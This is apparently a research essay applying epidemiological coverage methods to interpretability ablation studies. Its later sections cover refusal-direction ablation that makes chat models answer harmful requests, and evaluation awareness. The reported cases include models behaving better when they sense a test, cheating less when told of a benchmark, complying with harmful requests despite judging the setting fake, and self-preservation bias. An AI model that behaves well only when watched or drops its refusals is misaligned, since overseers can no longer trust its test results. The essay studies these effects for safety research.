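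The other approach uses a summary that captures everything relevant to the outcome. For an ablation study, an obvious candidate is the component's activation, $a(x)$. The researcher would check only that the study covers the same range of activations as the target, assuming that

$$E[e(x) \mid a(x)=a, \text{study}] = E[e(x) \mid a(x)=a, \text{target}].$$

In words, prompts with the same activation have the same average response to ablation, whether or not they are in the study. If the Latin neuron's activation is usually between 5 and 8 in plant descriptions, and ablation has an average effect of 3.5 logits on legal prompts in this range, the researcher could use 3.5 for the missing context without testing any plant descriptions. This would bring the average effect given firing to 3.95 logits.

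There is some reason to expect this to work, since zero ablation removes the same vector from the residual stream in two prompts with the same activation. But later layers combine this vector with everything else in the stream, so it may affect the output in one context and not in another. In the Gemma-2-9B example from Guo, Li and Chen, the larger internal change had the smaller effect on the output. That example compared two different features on one prompt, so it gives a reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't directly refute it.

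The researcher can test the assumption in contexts the study covers. If the neuron's activations were similar in legal documents and medical notes, the difference between 5 and 2 logits would be evidence against the assumption. That evidence would be weak, because there are only four medical prompts and the interval for their average effect extends to 5.2. Agreement across many well-covered contexts would make the assumption more plausible for plant descriptions, although they could still be an exception. Adding information such as document type or the predicted next word to the summary makes the assumption easier to believe, but again requires overlap on each added characteristic.

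### Which steps have been tested

The participation score, the weighted sum and D'Amour and colleagues' limits on classifiers are established statistics, and they apply to prompts as well as patients if their assumptions hold. ROOT and its extension by Liu and colleagues are newer and are supported by simulations and individual case studies. The five-step coverage check and the use of activation as a summary are proposals for interpretability. None of these statisticians tested them on a language model, so passing the check does not guarantee coverage.

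A researcher could test the coverage check and the classifier by choosing a component that fires in several well-covered contexts, hiding all the study prompts from one context, and seeing whether either method detects the gap. The researcher could then predict the ablation's effect on the hidden prompts from its effect on the remaining prompts with the same activation, and compare the prediction with the measured effect. Repeating this for many components and contexts would show how often activation is enough to predict the effect and how large the errors are when it isn't. Trial researchers can rarely run such a test because they would have to treat people their trial excluded, but an interpretability researcher only has to put the hidden prompts back and run the ablation.

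## What can be learned when no available prompt makes a component fire

A researcher can put hidden prompts back into a study only if someone has collected them. Sometimes nobody has a prompt that makes the component fire, or the prompts that do so cover only some of the relevant contexts. For example, a study of a Latin neuron may have no prompts that test it on plant descriptions. Zivich and colleagues (2022) list several standard ways epidemiologists respond to such a gap: narrowing the population, asking a different question, reporting a range of possible answers, and filling the gap with a statistical model. Interpretability researchers have a counterpart to each, and they can also search for the missing prompts directly.

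### Narrowing the claim

The safest response is to limit the claim to the prompts tested. A researcher who tested the legal-Latin neuron only on arithmetic can report that it has no effect on arithmetic. This claim needs no new assumption, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether deleting the neuron would damage the model.

*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a trial of text messages about testing for sexually transmitted infections. One message let people order a test kit online, and the other invited them to walk into a clinic. The researchers removed the women from the trial data to create a positivity violation, so that they could check each way of handling it against the full data. Among the men, 53% of those offered a kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those invited to a clinic.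 The target population was a simulated group of patients, 57% of them women.

An estimate for the male patients is valid but covers less than half of the target population. It is too high for the whole population, because the kits made less difference to women. The clinic still has to choose a message for its female patients, even if no one estimates the effect on women. The developer is in the same position, because keeping the neuron is also a decision made without an estimate of its effect.

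### Searching for prompts

The most direct way to find prompts that make a component fire is to run the model normally on a large and varied collection of text and save the passages with the highest activations. One pass covers every component. This works well for stochastic violations, but components that fire very rarely require enormous collections. If a neuron fires on one document in 10 million, a researcher needs about 30 million random documents for a 95% chance of finding one that makes it fire. A collection of web pages may also lack some kinds of text that users type, such as long conversations.

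A researcher can also construct an input. The gradient of the activation with respect to the input shows which small changes to the input would increase the activation. Starting from any prompt, the researcher swaps in the token that should raise the activation most, runs the model again and keeps the change if the activation rose. For a silent ReLU neuron, the gradient of the output is zero, so the search has to use the gradient of the value that enters the ReLU. Text changes by whole tokens, so the gradient is only a rough guide and the search can get stuck. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), searches of this kind often found no trigger for the rarest outputs tested. A successful search may produce a string of tokens that nobody would type.

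Language models can produce more natural candidates. In the simplest version, a second model proposes prompts, receives the activations they cause and tries again. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe a more systematic method. They studied a small model that writes children's stories and looked for stories that were unusually hard to read. Their procedure cuts a story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and then accepts or rejects the new version. In the long run, it draws each text $x$ with probability

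$$p_\lambda(x) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's normal probability of writing the text, $\phi(x)$ is the quantity of interest and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours extreme values. The factor $p(x)$ keeps the search close to text that the model would plausibly write. To find firing prompts, a researcher could let $\phi$ be a neuron's activation and make $\lambda$ negative, which favours high activations.

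A prompt found in any of these ways proves that the component can fire, and ablating the component on that prompt measures a real effect. The prompt does not show how often the component fires in user traffic. The effect may be unrepresentative, because a search for high activations finds extreme cases. If a neuron usually reaches an activation of 2 in user traffic but the search finds prompts that drive it to 40, the average effect over those prompts could be far larger than the average effect in user traffic. A failed search is only weak evidence that the component cannot fire, because the search may have been poor.

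### Estimating the probability of rare events

Dorman and colleagues distinguish exploring what rare events look like from estimating how likely they are. Importance sampling connects the two. It draws samples from a process that makes the rare event common, then weights each sample to correct for this:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, $q$ is the distribution the researcher samples from, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 samples show the event, and each of those 200 was 2,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. Each then has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005, and the estimated probability is $200 \times 0.0005 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000.

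*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often models give harmful answers. It first showed that a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

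To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they added a vector to the model's activations that made harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered model, and reweighted the results to match the original model. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Importance sampling has its own positivity condition, which is that the sampling distribution $q$ must give a non-zero probability to every answer the original model could give. Mixing some of the original model into the altered one guarantees this.

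Other recent methods differ mainly in how they steer the sampling. An ideal guide would give, at every point in an answer, the chance that the rare event will still happen. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this chance, before the first token, is the probability the researcher wants to estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations as an approximate guide. Its method samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards the partial answers that look most likely to lead to the event.

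These methods are mostly used to study rare outputs for a fixed prompt, while a silent component usually needs a rare prompt to make it fire. The distinction matters because Angell and colleagues found that harmlessly rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu study a problem closer to that of a silent component. They draw prompts at random from a given distribution and estimate how often a chosen token becomes the model's top prediction, when that probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

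Their method, called GA-AMLS, breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of one in a million could consist of six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10:

1. Record the model's final internal state on many ordinary prompts, and fit a probability distribution to those states.
2. Score each state by how far the target token's logit is above or below the highest competing logit.
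3. Discard the lower-scoring states, copy the rest and vary the copies at random, in a way that follows the fitted distribution.
4. Repeat until the target token has the highest logit, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS with earlier methods on transformers with one, two or four layers. They took the true probabilities from earlier work that ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, so an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in each sample. The methods that searched for actual token sequences often estimated exactly zero. The best earlier method recombines parts of observed internal states as if they were independent, which turns 1,000 states into a million candidates. It avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest events. GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more from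 token to token. The better choice depends on which kind of error does more harm, and a safety auditor might prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

A researcher could adapt the method to score states by how close they bring a neuron to firing. The estimate would still apply only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. If those prompts were all arithmetic, the correct estimate for the legal-Latin neuron would be zero. The method also varies internal states instead of text, so it could count states that no prompt produces. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a fitted distribution that didn't match the model's rare states.

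Importance sampling over prompts requires the exact probability of each prompt under the target distribution. A researcher can calculate this for prompts generated from a template, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given paragraph.

### Forcing the component on

If no prompt makes a component fire, a researcher can write an activation into it by patching, or steer the model by adding a vector to its internal state, such as the vector the component would add if it fired. With no natural firing to copy, the researcher has to choose the strength of the activation or vector. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

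Suppose setting the legal-Latin neuron to 10 on an addition prompt raises the logit of "corpus" by 5. This shows that the rest of the model can respond to the neuron, but it doesn't measure what the neuron contributes in a court opinion, where many other components would be active alongside it. Some of them might already raise that logit, and later layers might amplify the neuron's signal or cancel it.

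Grant and colleagues show that interventions can easily create states that a model would never produce by itself. For example, suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and an intervention combines the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). Both values are normal, but the resulting state (1, 1) lies about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that some pair of natural states causes this problem unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

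Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on trained models. One adds the average difference between two classes of input, one replaces a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and one learns which directions to swap between runs. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another. They stress that this doesn't necessarily make the conclusions wrong.

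Some of these divergences are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to that input doesn't change what the layer computes. If the rest of the model uses only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 5 doesn't change the output. But whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final output could still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

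A divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" as Grant and colleagues call it, if it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs of that kind do not activate. In their example, a network adds the outputs of three ReLU units to get a score and assigns an input to class A if the score is above zero. Classes A and B each have two kinds of input, and the researcher adds the average difference between A and B states to each B state.

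| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both kinds of B input as A, but the first kind crosses the threshold only because unit 3 fires, which it never does on natural inputs. The researcher would get the expected behaviour from a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use, and could mistake it for how the network recognises A.

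As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. Unit 3 then stops firing and the score drops to 0, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. This check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is not a typical A state either. It is the midpoint between the two natural A states, and it scores 0 although both of them score above 0.

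Hidden pathways can also have delayed consequences. In an extension of the example, the altered state gives the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it gives a third answer, C, which the network would not normally choose there. Nobody can test every context, so a researcher who forces a component to fire in a few of them could miss such a change.

### A correction that needs natural examples

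Grant and colleagues propose an extra training term for methods that learn which directions to swap. Suppose a swap should produce a state in which one variable is "red" and another is "square". The researcher averages the natural states that represent a red square, and the extra term penalises the swapped state's distance from this average.

Adding a small penalty on a 7-billion-parameter language model moved the altered states closer to natural ones and kept the swaps about as accurate. A modified version, tested on artificial data, cut the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. It also made the learned directions work better on held-out classes. Grant and colleagues present the correction as a first step, because smaller divergences can still activate hidden pathways and there is no general method in their work for identifying which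 divergences are harmful.

The correction doesn't help when a component never fires, because it requires natural states in which the component is on, and the researcher has none. The best available substitute may be to choose prompts that resemble the expected context, such as English contracts without any Latin, and to try a range of modest activations.

Forcing a component to activate can still help researchers find prompts that make it fire naturally. If turning on an unfamiliar neuron raises the logits of "corpus" and "habeas", the researcher has good reason to try legal text. If the neuron fires on some of that text, an ordinary ablation on those prompts would test whether it helps predict legal terms.

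### Filling the gap with outside knowledge

A statistical model can extend a pattern from the covered cases to the missing ones. In *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works by simulating an HIV drug trial. The trial admitted only people with CD4 counts (a measure of immune cells) of 300 or less, while the target population included people with higher counts.

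In one simulation, the effect of treatment kept rising along the same straight line above 300. Extending the line gave an average error of 1%, and 95% of its confidence intervals contained the true effect. In a second simulation, the effect stopped rising at 300 and fell at very high counts. Extending the line overestimated the average effect by 22%, and only 7% of the intervals contained the true value. The effect followed a straight line throughout the trial's range in both simulations, so researchers could not have detected the problem from the trial data.

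The same could happen with activations. A researcher might measure a neuron's effect at activations up to 5 and extrapolate linearly to 10, but the response of later layers could level off at 6.

In both of their 2024 papers, Zivich and colleagues recommend what they call synthesis, which combines a statistical model for the covered cases with a second model for the others, built from outside knowledge such as earlier trials, drug chemistry or expert opinion. In the text-message study, the second model adjusts the men's results to predict the women's. The researchers took the adjustment from the full trial, which included women, as a stand-in for good outside knowledge. Applied to the men's raw rates without correcting for age, it predicts that 39% of women would take a test if offered a kit and 23% would if invited to a clinic. The difference for the whole clinic is then about 23 percentage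 points, compared with 32 for men alone.

The accuracy of a synthesis depends on the outside knowledge it uses. If the adjustment has the right size but the wrong sign, the same calculation gives about 41 points, which is further from the truth than the result of ignoring the difference between men and women. Zivich and colleagues advise researchers to use a range of plausible adjustments, which widens the final interval. They also argue that simpler methods can hide stronger assumptions. For example, applying the men's result to women amounts to a synthesis that assumes, with no uncertainty, that the adjustment is zero.

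### Reading a component's role from its weights

Epidemiologists have to piece together outside knowledge about the body, but interpretability researchers can read every weight in a model exactly. For a ReLU neuron, the activation is

$$a = \max(0,\; w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ is the vector that the neuron receives, $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ holds its input weights and $b$ is its bias. When it fires, the neuron adds $a\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the residual stream. If $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to calculate the logit of token $t$, and we leave out the final rescaling, the neuron's direct contribution to that logit is

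$$a\,(w_{\mathrm{out}}\cdot u_t).$$

Suppose that $w_{\mathrm{out}}\cdot u_t$ is 0.5 for "corpus". An activation of 10 then directly adds 5 to the logit for "corpus". The researcher can calculate this without a prompt that makes the neuron fire, but cannot tell from that neuron's weights alone how strongly it fires on real text or how later layers respond when it does.

A researcher could use such a prediction like the second model in a synthesis. In the earlier example with three contexts, the average effect given firing was $3.6 + 0.1\tau_1$ logits, where $\tau_1$ was the unknown effect in plant descriptions. If the researcher predicts from the weights that $\tau_1$ is between 2 and 5 logits, the average is between 3.8 and 4.1 logits. Before relying on this range, the researcher should check whether the same method predicts the measured effects in legal documents and medical notes. If its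 predictions there are off by several logits, the range for plant descriptions should be at least that much wider.

Weights can occasionally prove that a neuron never fires. Many transformers rescale the vector that enters each feed-forward block to a fixed length, which is about $\sqrt{d}$ for a vector with $d$ entries. After absorbing any other scaling into the weights and bias, we have

$$w_{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x + b \;\leq\; \lVert w_{\mathrm{in}}\rVert\sqrt{d} + b.$$

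For a vector with 4,096 entries, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. If the input weights have length 0.5 and the bias is −40, the largest possible value is $32 - 40 = -8$, so the neuron can never fire. If the bias is −2, some vector could make the neuron fire, but the calculation doesn't show whether any prompt produces that vector. Few neurons are likely to have a bias negative enough for this proof to work, but for those that do, it would settle the question that Voita and colleagues had to leave open.

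There are also indirect sources of knowledge, such as the attention patterns from which Li and colleagues predicted behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

### Parameter decomposition still depends on data

Reading weights is harder when a mechanism involves many neurons. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to solve this by dividing the weights themselves into meaningful parts. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces,

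$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

The piece $u_c v_c^{\top}$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in the input and writes that amount along $u_c$. A matrix can be divided into such pieces in many ways. The method searches for a division in which only a few pieces are needed on any given input, and ablating any combination of the others barely changes the model's output. During training, an adversarial procedure searches for the combination of partial ablations that changes the output most.

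Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had clear roles, such as helping to close brackets or choose between "his" and "her". As a proof of concept, the researchers edited weights by hand to rewrite part of the model's method for predicting emotions.

Although the results describe weights, the method decides which pieces matter by running the model on text. If that text never uses a mechanism, ablating the mechanism's pieces never changes the output. The adversarial procedure varies the ablation but not the prompts, so it would not detect the missed mechanism. The mechanism's weights are still somewhere in the decomposition, because all the pieces and a remainder must add up to the original matrix. But nothing in the training favors separating an unused mechanism from the others or keeping it in one piece. If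 the text contained no Latin, the legal-Latin mechanism could end up in the remainder or scattered across several pieces.

Researchers also depend on data to interpret the pieces, since they look partly at the passages on which each piece is active. Gaps are less likely in a large and varied collection of text than in a template of 75,000 sums, but parameter decomposition still moves the coverage problem from the study prompts to the text used for the decomposition.

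### Bounds on the missing effect

If the outcome has natural limits, a researcher can report a range without assuming anything about the missing context. Return to the neuron with 60% of its firings in legal documents, 30% in medical notes and 10% in plant descriptions, and let the outcome be the probability of the correct next token. Suppose the average effects are 0.5 in legal documents and 0.4 in medical notes. The effect in plant descriptions, $\tau_1$, is unknown but must lie between −1 and 1. The average effect given firing is

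$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.1\,\tau_1 = 0.42 + 0.1\,\tau_1,$$

so it lies between 0.32 and 0.52. The range is twice as wide as the missing share. If no prompt in any context makes the neuron fire, the missing share is 100% and the range runs from −1 to 1, which the researcher knew before starting.

Records of normal runs can narrow the range. Suppose privacy rules prevent the researcher from running the plant descriptions, but in logged runs the model gave the correct token an average probability of 0.3 where the neuron fired. Ablation could lower that probability by at most 0.3 or raise it by at most 0.7, so the effect lies between −0.7 and 0.3, and the overall average effect lies between 0.35 and 0.45.

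Outside knowledge can supply limits when the outcome has none, or tighten existing ones. Zivich and colleagues used it to estimate how much better two HIV drugs were than one for American women in the 1990s. The trial covered women with CD4 counts between 124 and 771, a range that included 71% of the target population, with 20% below it and 9% above. For women in the range, the second drug raised the later CD4 count by an estimated 78 cells per cubic millimetre. Earlier drug studies suggested that the second drug was unlikely to do harm, but they cautiously allowed for a loss of 20 cells in each group outside the range. They set the largest possible gain at 150 cells for the low group and 100 for the high group. Combining the three groups gave an average benefit between 50 and 94 cells, and allowing for sampling error widened this to between 23 and 120.

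Extending a statistical model to the uncovered women instead gave a single estimate of 51 cells, with a 95% interval from −47 to 150. Because that interval includes zero, the bounds supported a firmer conclusion, that two drugs were better on average, but this conclusion depends on accepting the limits taken from the earlier studies.

In a sensitivity analysis, we start from the conclusion and work out what would overturn it. In the neuron example, the average effect is positive even in the worst case, where the effect in plant descriptions is −1. The average over the covered contexts is $0.42/0.9$, or about 0.47, so the missing share would have to be about 32% instead of 10% for the worst-case overall average to fall to zero.

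The worst case is often implausible, and Huang objects that ranges without assumptions become extremely wide as the missing share grows. Her alternative describes a violation by two numbers, the share of the target that is missing and how much of the variation in effects comes from the difference between missing and covered units. To summarise how large both would have to be, she calculates

$$\mathrm{ORV} = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{|\hat\tau|}{\sigma},$$

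where $\hat\tau$ is the estimated average effect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual effects among the covered units. For the cash grants in Uganda, the value was 0.37 for hours of training and 0.18 for earnings. The estimated effect on earnings would therefore fall to zero if the experiment missed 18% of the population and that group's difference from the rest explained 18% of the variation in effects. The finding on training is more robust.

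Researchers cannot observe $\sigma$ in a trial, so Huang uses an upper limit, but they can calculate it directly in an ablation study. If the neuron's effects have a standard deviation of 0.4, then $r$ is about 1.17 and the ORV is 0.54. The average would stay positive even if a fairly large and unusual context were missing.

Neither bounds nor the ORV reveals the effect in plant descriptions, so a researcher who wants to know it still needs a plant description on which the neuron fires.

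## Which safety-relevant mechanisms can be tested with prompts

Plant descriptions are easy to find, so a researcher studying the Latin neuron could probably close that gap in an afternoon. Suitable prompts are often much harder to get for the mechanisms that safety researchers want to study. Refusal is an exception, because anyone can write a request that a chat model will refuse. But it is almost impossible to write a prompt containing a secret trigger without knowing the trigger, and it is hard to write test prompts that don't look like a test.

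### Refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can write harmful and harmless requests in any quantity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used such requests to look for the mechanism behind refusal. They recorded a model's internal states on both kinds of request and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a vector called the refusal direction. If $\hat{r}$ is this vector scaled to length 1, they ablated it by removing the part of each internal state $x$ that lies along it:

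$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

They ablated the direction at every layer and token position, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The chat models normally refused nearly all of them, but after the ablation they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Like any other component, a direction has an activation, $x \cdot \hat{r}$. We can say it fires when this number exceeds a threshold between its usual values on harmless and harmful requests. Coverage is hardly a problem for the kinds of request used to find the direction, because a researcher can't calculate the direction without prompts on which it fires.

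Coverage of other kinds of request is less certain. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example of what an intervention can support. It can show that changing the activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

### Refusing for different reasons

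Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 categories of prompt that models tend to refuse, including requests for help with crimes, incomplete questions, and questions that presuppose the model has a body. For each category, they calculated a direction from 32 such prompts and 32 harmless ones. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

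They then ablated each direction on the same set of harmful prompts that the models normally refused. The table gives the share of refusals that disappeared for six of the directions.

| Prompts used to find the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Questions that presuppose a body | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
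| Incomplete questions | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

On Gemma, no direction derived from a single category removed more than 14.1% of refusals, but the direction derived from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81.1%. The varied prompt set clearly helped, but this result doesn't show whether the direction would work on a category outside those 11.

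Joad and colleagues also write that ablating the safety direction made refusals collapse on safety prompts, while refusal rates on the non-safety categories stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the general safety direction removed at most 14.1% of refusals. The categories seem to differ, but it is unclear by how much.

Adding the directions to Gemma's activations at high strength hides these differences. When Joad and colleagues did this, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in style. Some stressed that the model isn't human, and others cited safety or the law.

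Joad and colleagues also scored each learned feature by taking the share of refused harmful prompts on which it fired and subtracting the share of answered harmless prompts on which it fired. A small core of features scored highly in many categories, and a longer tail did so in only one or a few, such as features linked to legal disclaimers. A study that used only requests for help with crimes might never activate some of the features in the tail. The researchers read the features only at the position just before the model's reply, so they would have missed any that fire only earlier in the request. They also cite work on refusal features that ordinary requests would not reveal, because these features stay dormant until a researcher suppresses others.

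### Refusal in other models and formats

The result varies between models too. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a test on harmful requests that were not used to find the direction. Ablation cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo and from 100% to 0% in Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. One possible reason is that the researchers ablated the direction at a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated it at every layer.

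The size of the effect also depends on how often the model refuses before the ablation. OLMo refused 25% of requests in a set that included borderline cases and 57.5% in a harmful set, which rose to 62% when the researchers changed the prompt format. On the set with borderline cases, an ablation could therefore lower the refusal rate by at most 25 points.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) extended the test to four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Ablation made all four comply with harmful requests more often, but the direction was harder to separate from the models' general abilities than in ordinary chat models. An ablation that damages general ability is harder to interpret, since the damage itself may stop a model from refusing.

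The choice of outcome matters here, as it did for the legal-Latin neuron. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated parts of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B and sorted the model's responses to 20 harmful requests. Formal refusals fell from 100% to 75%, but another 15% of responses were deflections, such as a comment that the request was dangerous. Only two responses (10%) were neither formal refusals nor deflections. Counting only phrases like "I cannot" would have overestimated how much the ablation weakened refusal.

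*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not generalize to ordinary web text. When researchers notice such a gap in their tests of refusal, they can usually fix it by writing more requests of the missing kind.

### Representations of being tested

A model can also represent that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness or test-awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect this from a model's activations. In every model they studied, the best classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random non-test prompt more than 70% of the time. In the Olmo models, the signal was present before any training as an assistant. It grew during the first stage of that training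 and then stayed stable, while the effect of artificially strengthening or weakening it kept growing.

Coverage fails in the opposite direction here, because test prompts easily activate the representation, but it may be inactive in real use, which is the target distribution. A researcher can therefore measure what the representation does during tests, but lacks data on how the rest of the model behaves without it. If a component for some harmful behaviour is active only when the model doesn't represent that it is being tested, that component could stay inactive throughout the study.

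One response is to suppress the representation and see what the model does on the same test prompts. To treat the result as a forecast, the researcher has to assume that

$$E[Y_{\mathrm{suppressed}} \mid \text{test prompts}] = E[Y \mid \text{real prompts}],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the model behaves harmfully and 0 otherwise. This would hold if the test prompts otherwise resembled real ones and suppression removed the representation and nothing else. Suppose the harmful rate is 1% in tests and 9% with suppression. If real users rarely create the tempting situations built into the tests, the rate in real use could be far below 9%. If suppression only partly works, it could be above 9%.

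Researchers can also try to suppress the representation with a prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Stating in the instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Changing the wording worked better than adding vectors to the activations. It's unclear whether this would work as well on a model that has good reason to doubt such statements.

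### What happened when developers suppressed test-awareness

Anthropic has published several such experiments in its system cards, which report how it tested each of its Claude models before release. In 2025 it suppressed test-related representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hua reports that this sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. *Balancing rigor and utility* gives the rates as 0% normally and 8% with suppression.

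Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a similar experiment. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made the model cooperate more with human misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

The increase in cooperation has at least two possible explanations. The model may have behaved better because it internally represented the situation as a test, in which case its ordinary scores are too favourable. Or the suppressed vectors may also have carried suspicion of the user, which would help the model refuse real criminals. The second explanation is plausible because, in the same summary's example of a conversation about a darknet marketplace, a tool that translates activations into words described both a safety evaluation and "escalating user manipulation".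 To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need prompts that look like tests but contain no manipulation, and prompts that contain manipulation but don't look like tests.

Experiments on open models have given mixed results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing the representation of test-awareness did not increase the measured bias in either model tested. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, strengthening the representation lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. We would expect both results if the representation can affect the answer but was mostly inactive on those prompts. Keywords suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's normal responses, though a keyword search misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

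Suppressing test-awareness doesn't always uncover worse behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the opposite effect in an 8-billion-parameter model steered on 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "deployment" made the model safer and steering towards "evaluation" made it less safe, by 7.5 percentage points in each case, while random vectors had no effect.

### Newer system cards

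More recent system cards devote more attention to how often a model internally represents its situation as a test. For the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026), an automated investigator compared what the model wrote with verbal descriptions of its activations. In one simulated conversation, a user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model kept pointing the user towards friends and a therapist, and nobody mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "reward-model scoring example".

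The investigator also found cases where the model represented the environment as fake and complied with a harmful request anyway, so test-awareness did not always accompany good behaviour. Because Anthropic mostly drew these cases from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, they show that such states occur but not how often. All the activations came from an early version of the model.

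According to cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card for Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, reports that test-awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures rely on a judge model's reading of the activations. cheema's main objection is that the card hardly estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The equivalent in an ablation study would be reporting how often a mechanism fires without reporting its average effect when it does.

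A simple comparison of prompts can give part of the answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one environment, but it suggests that a finding about one model may not hold for the next version.

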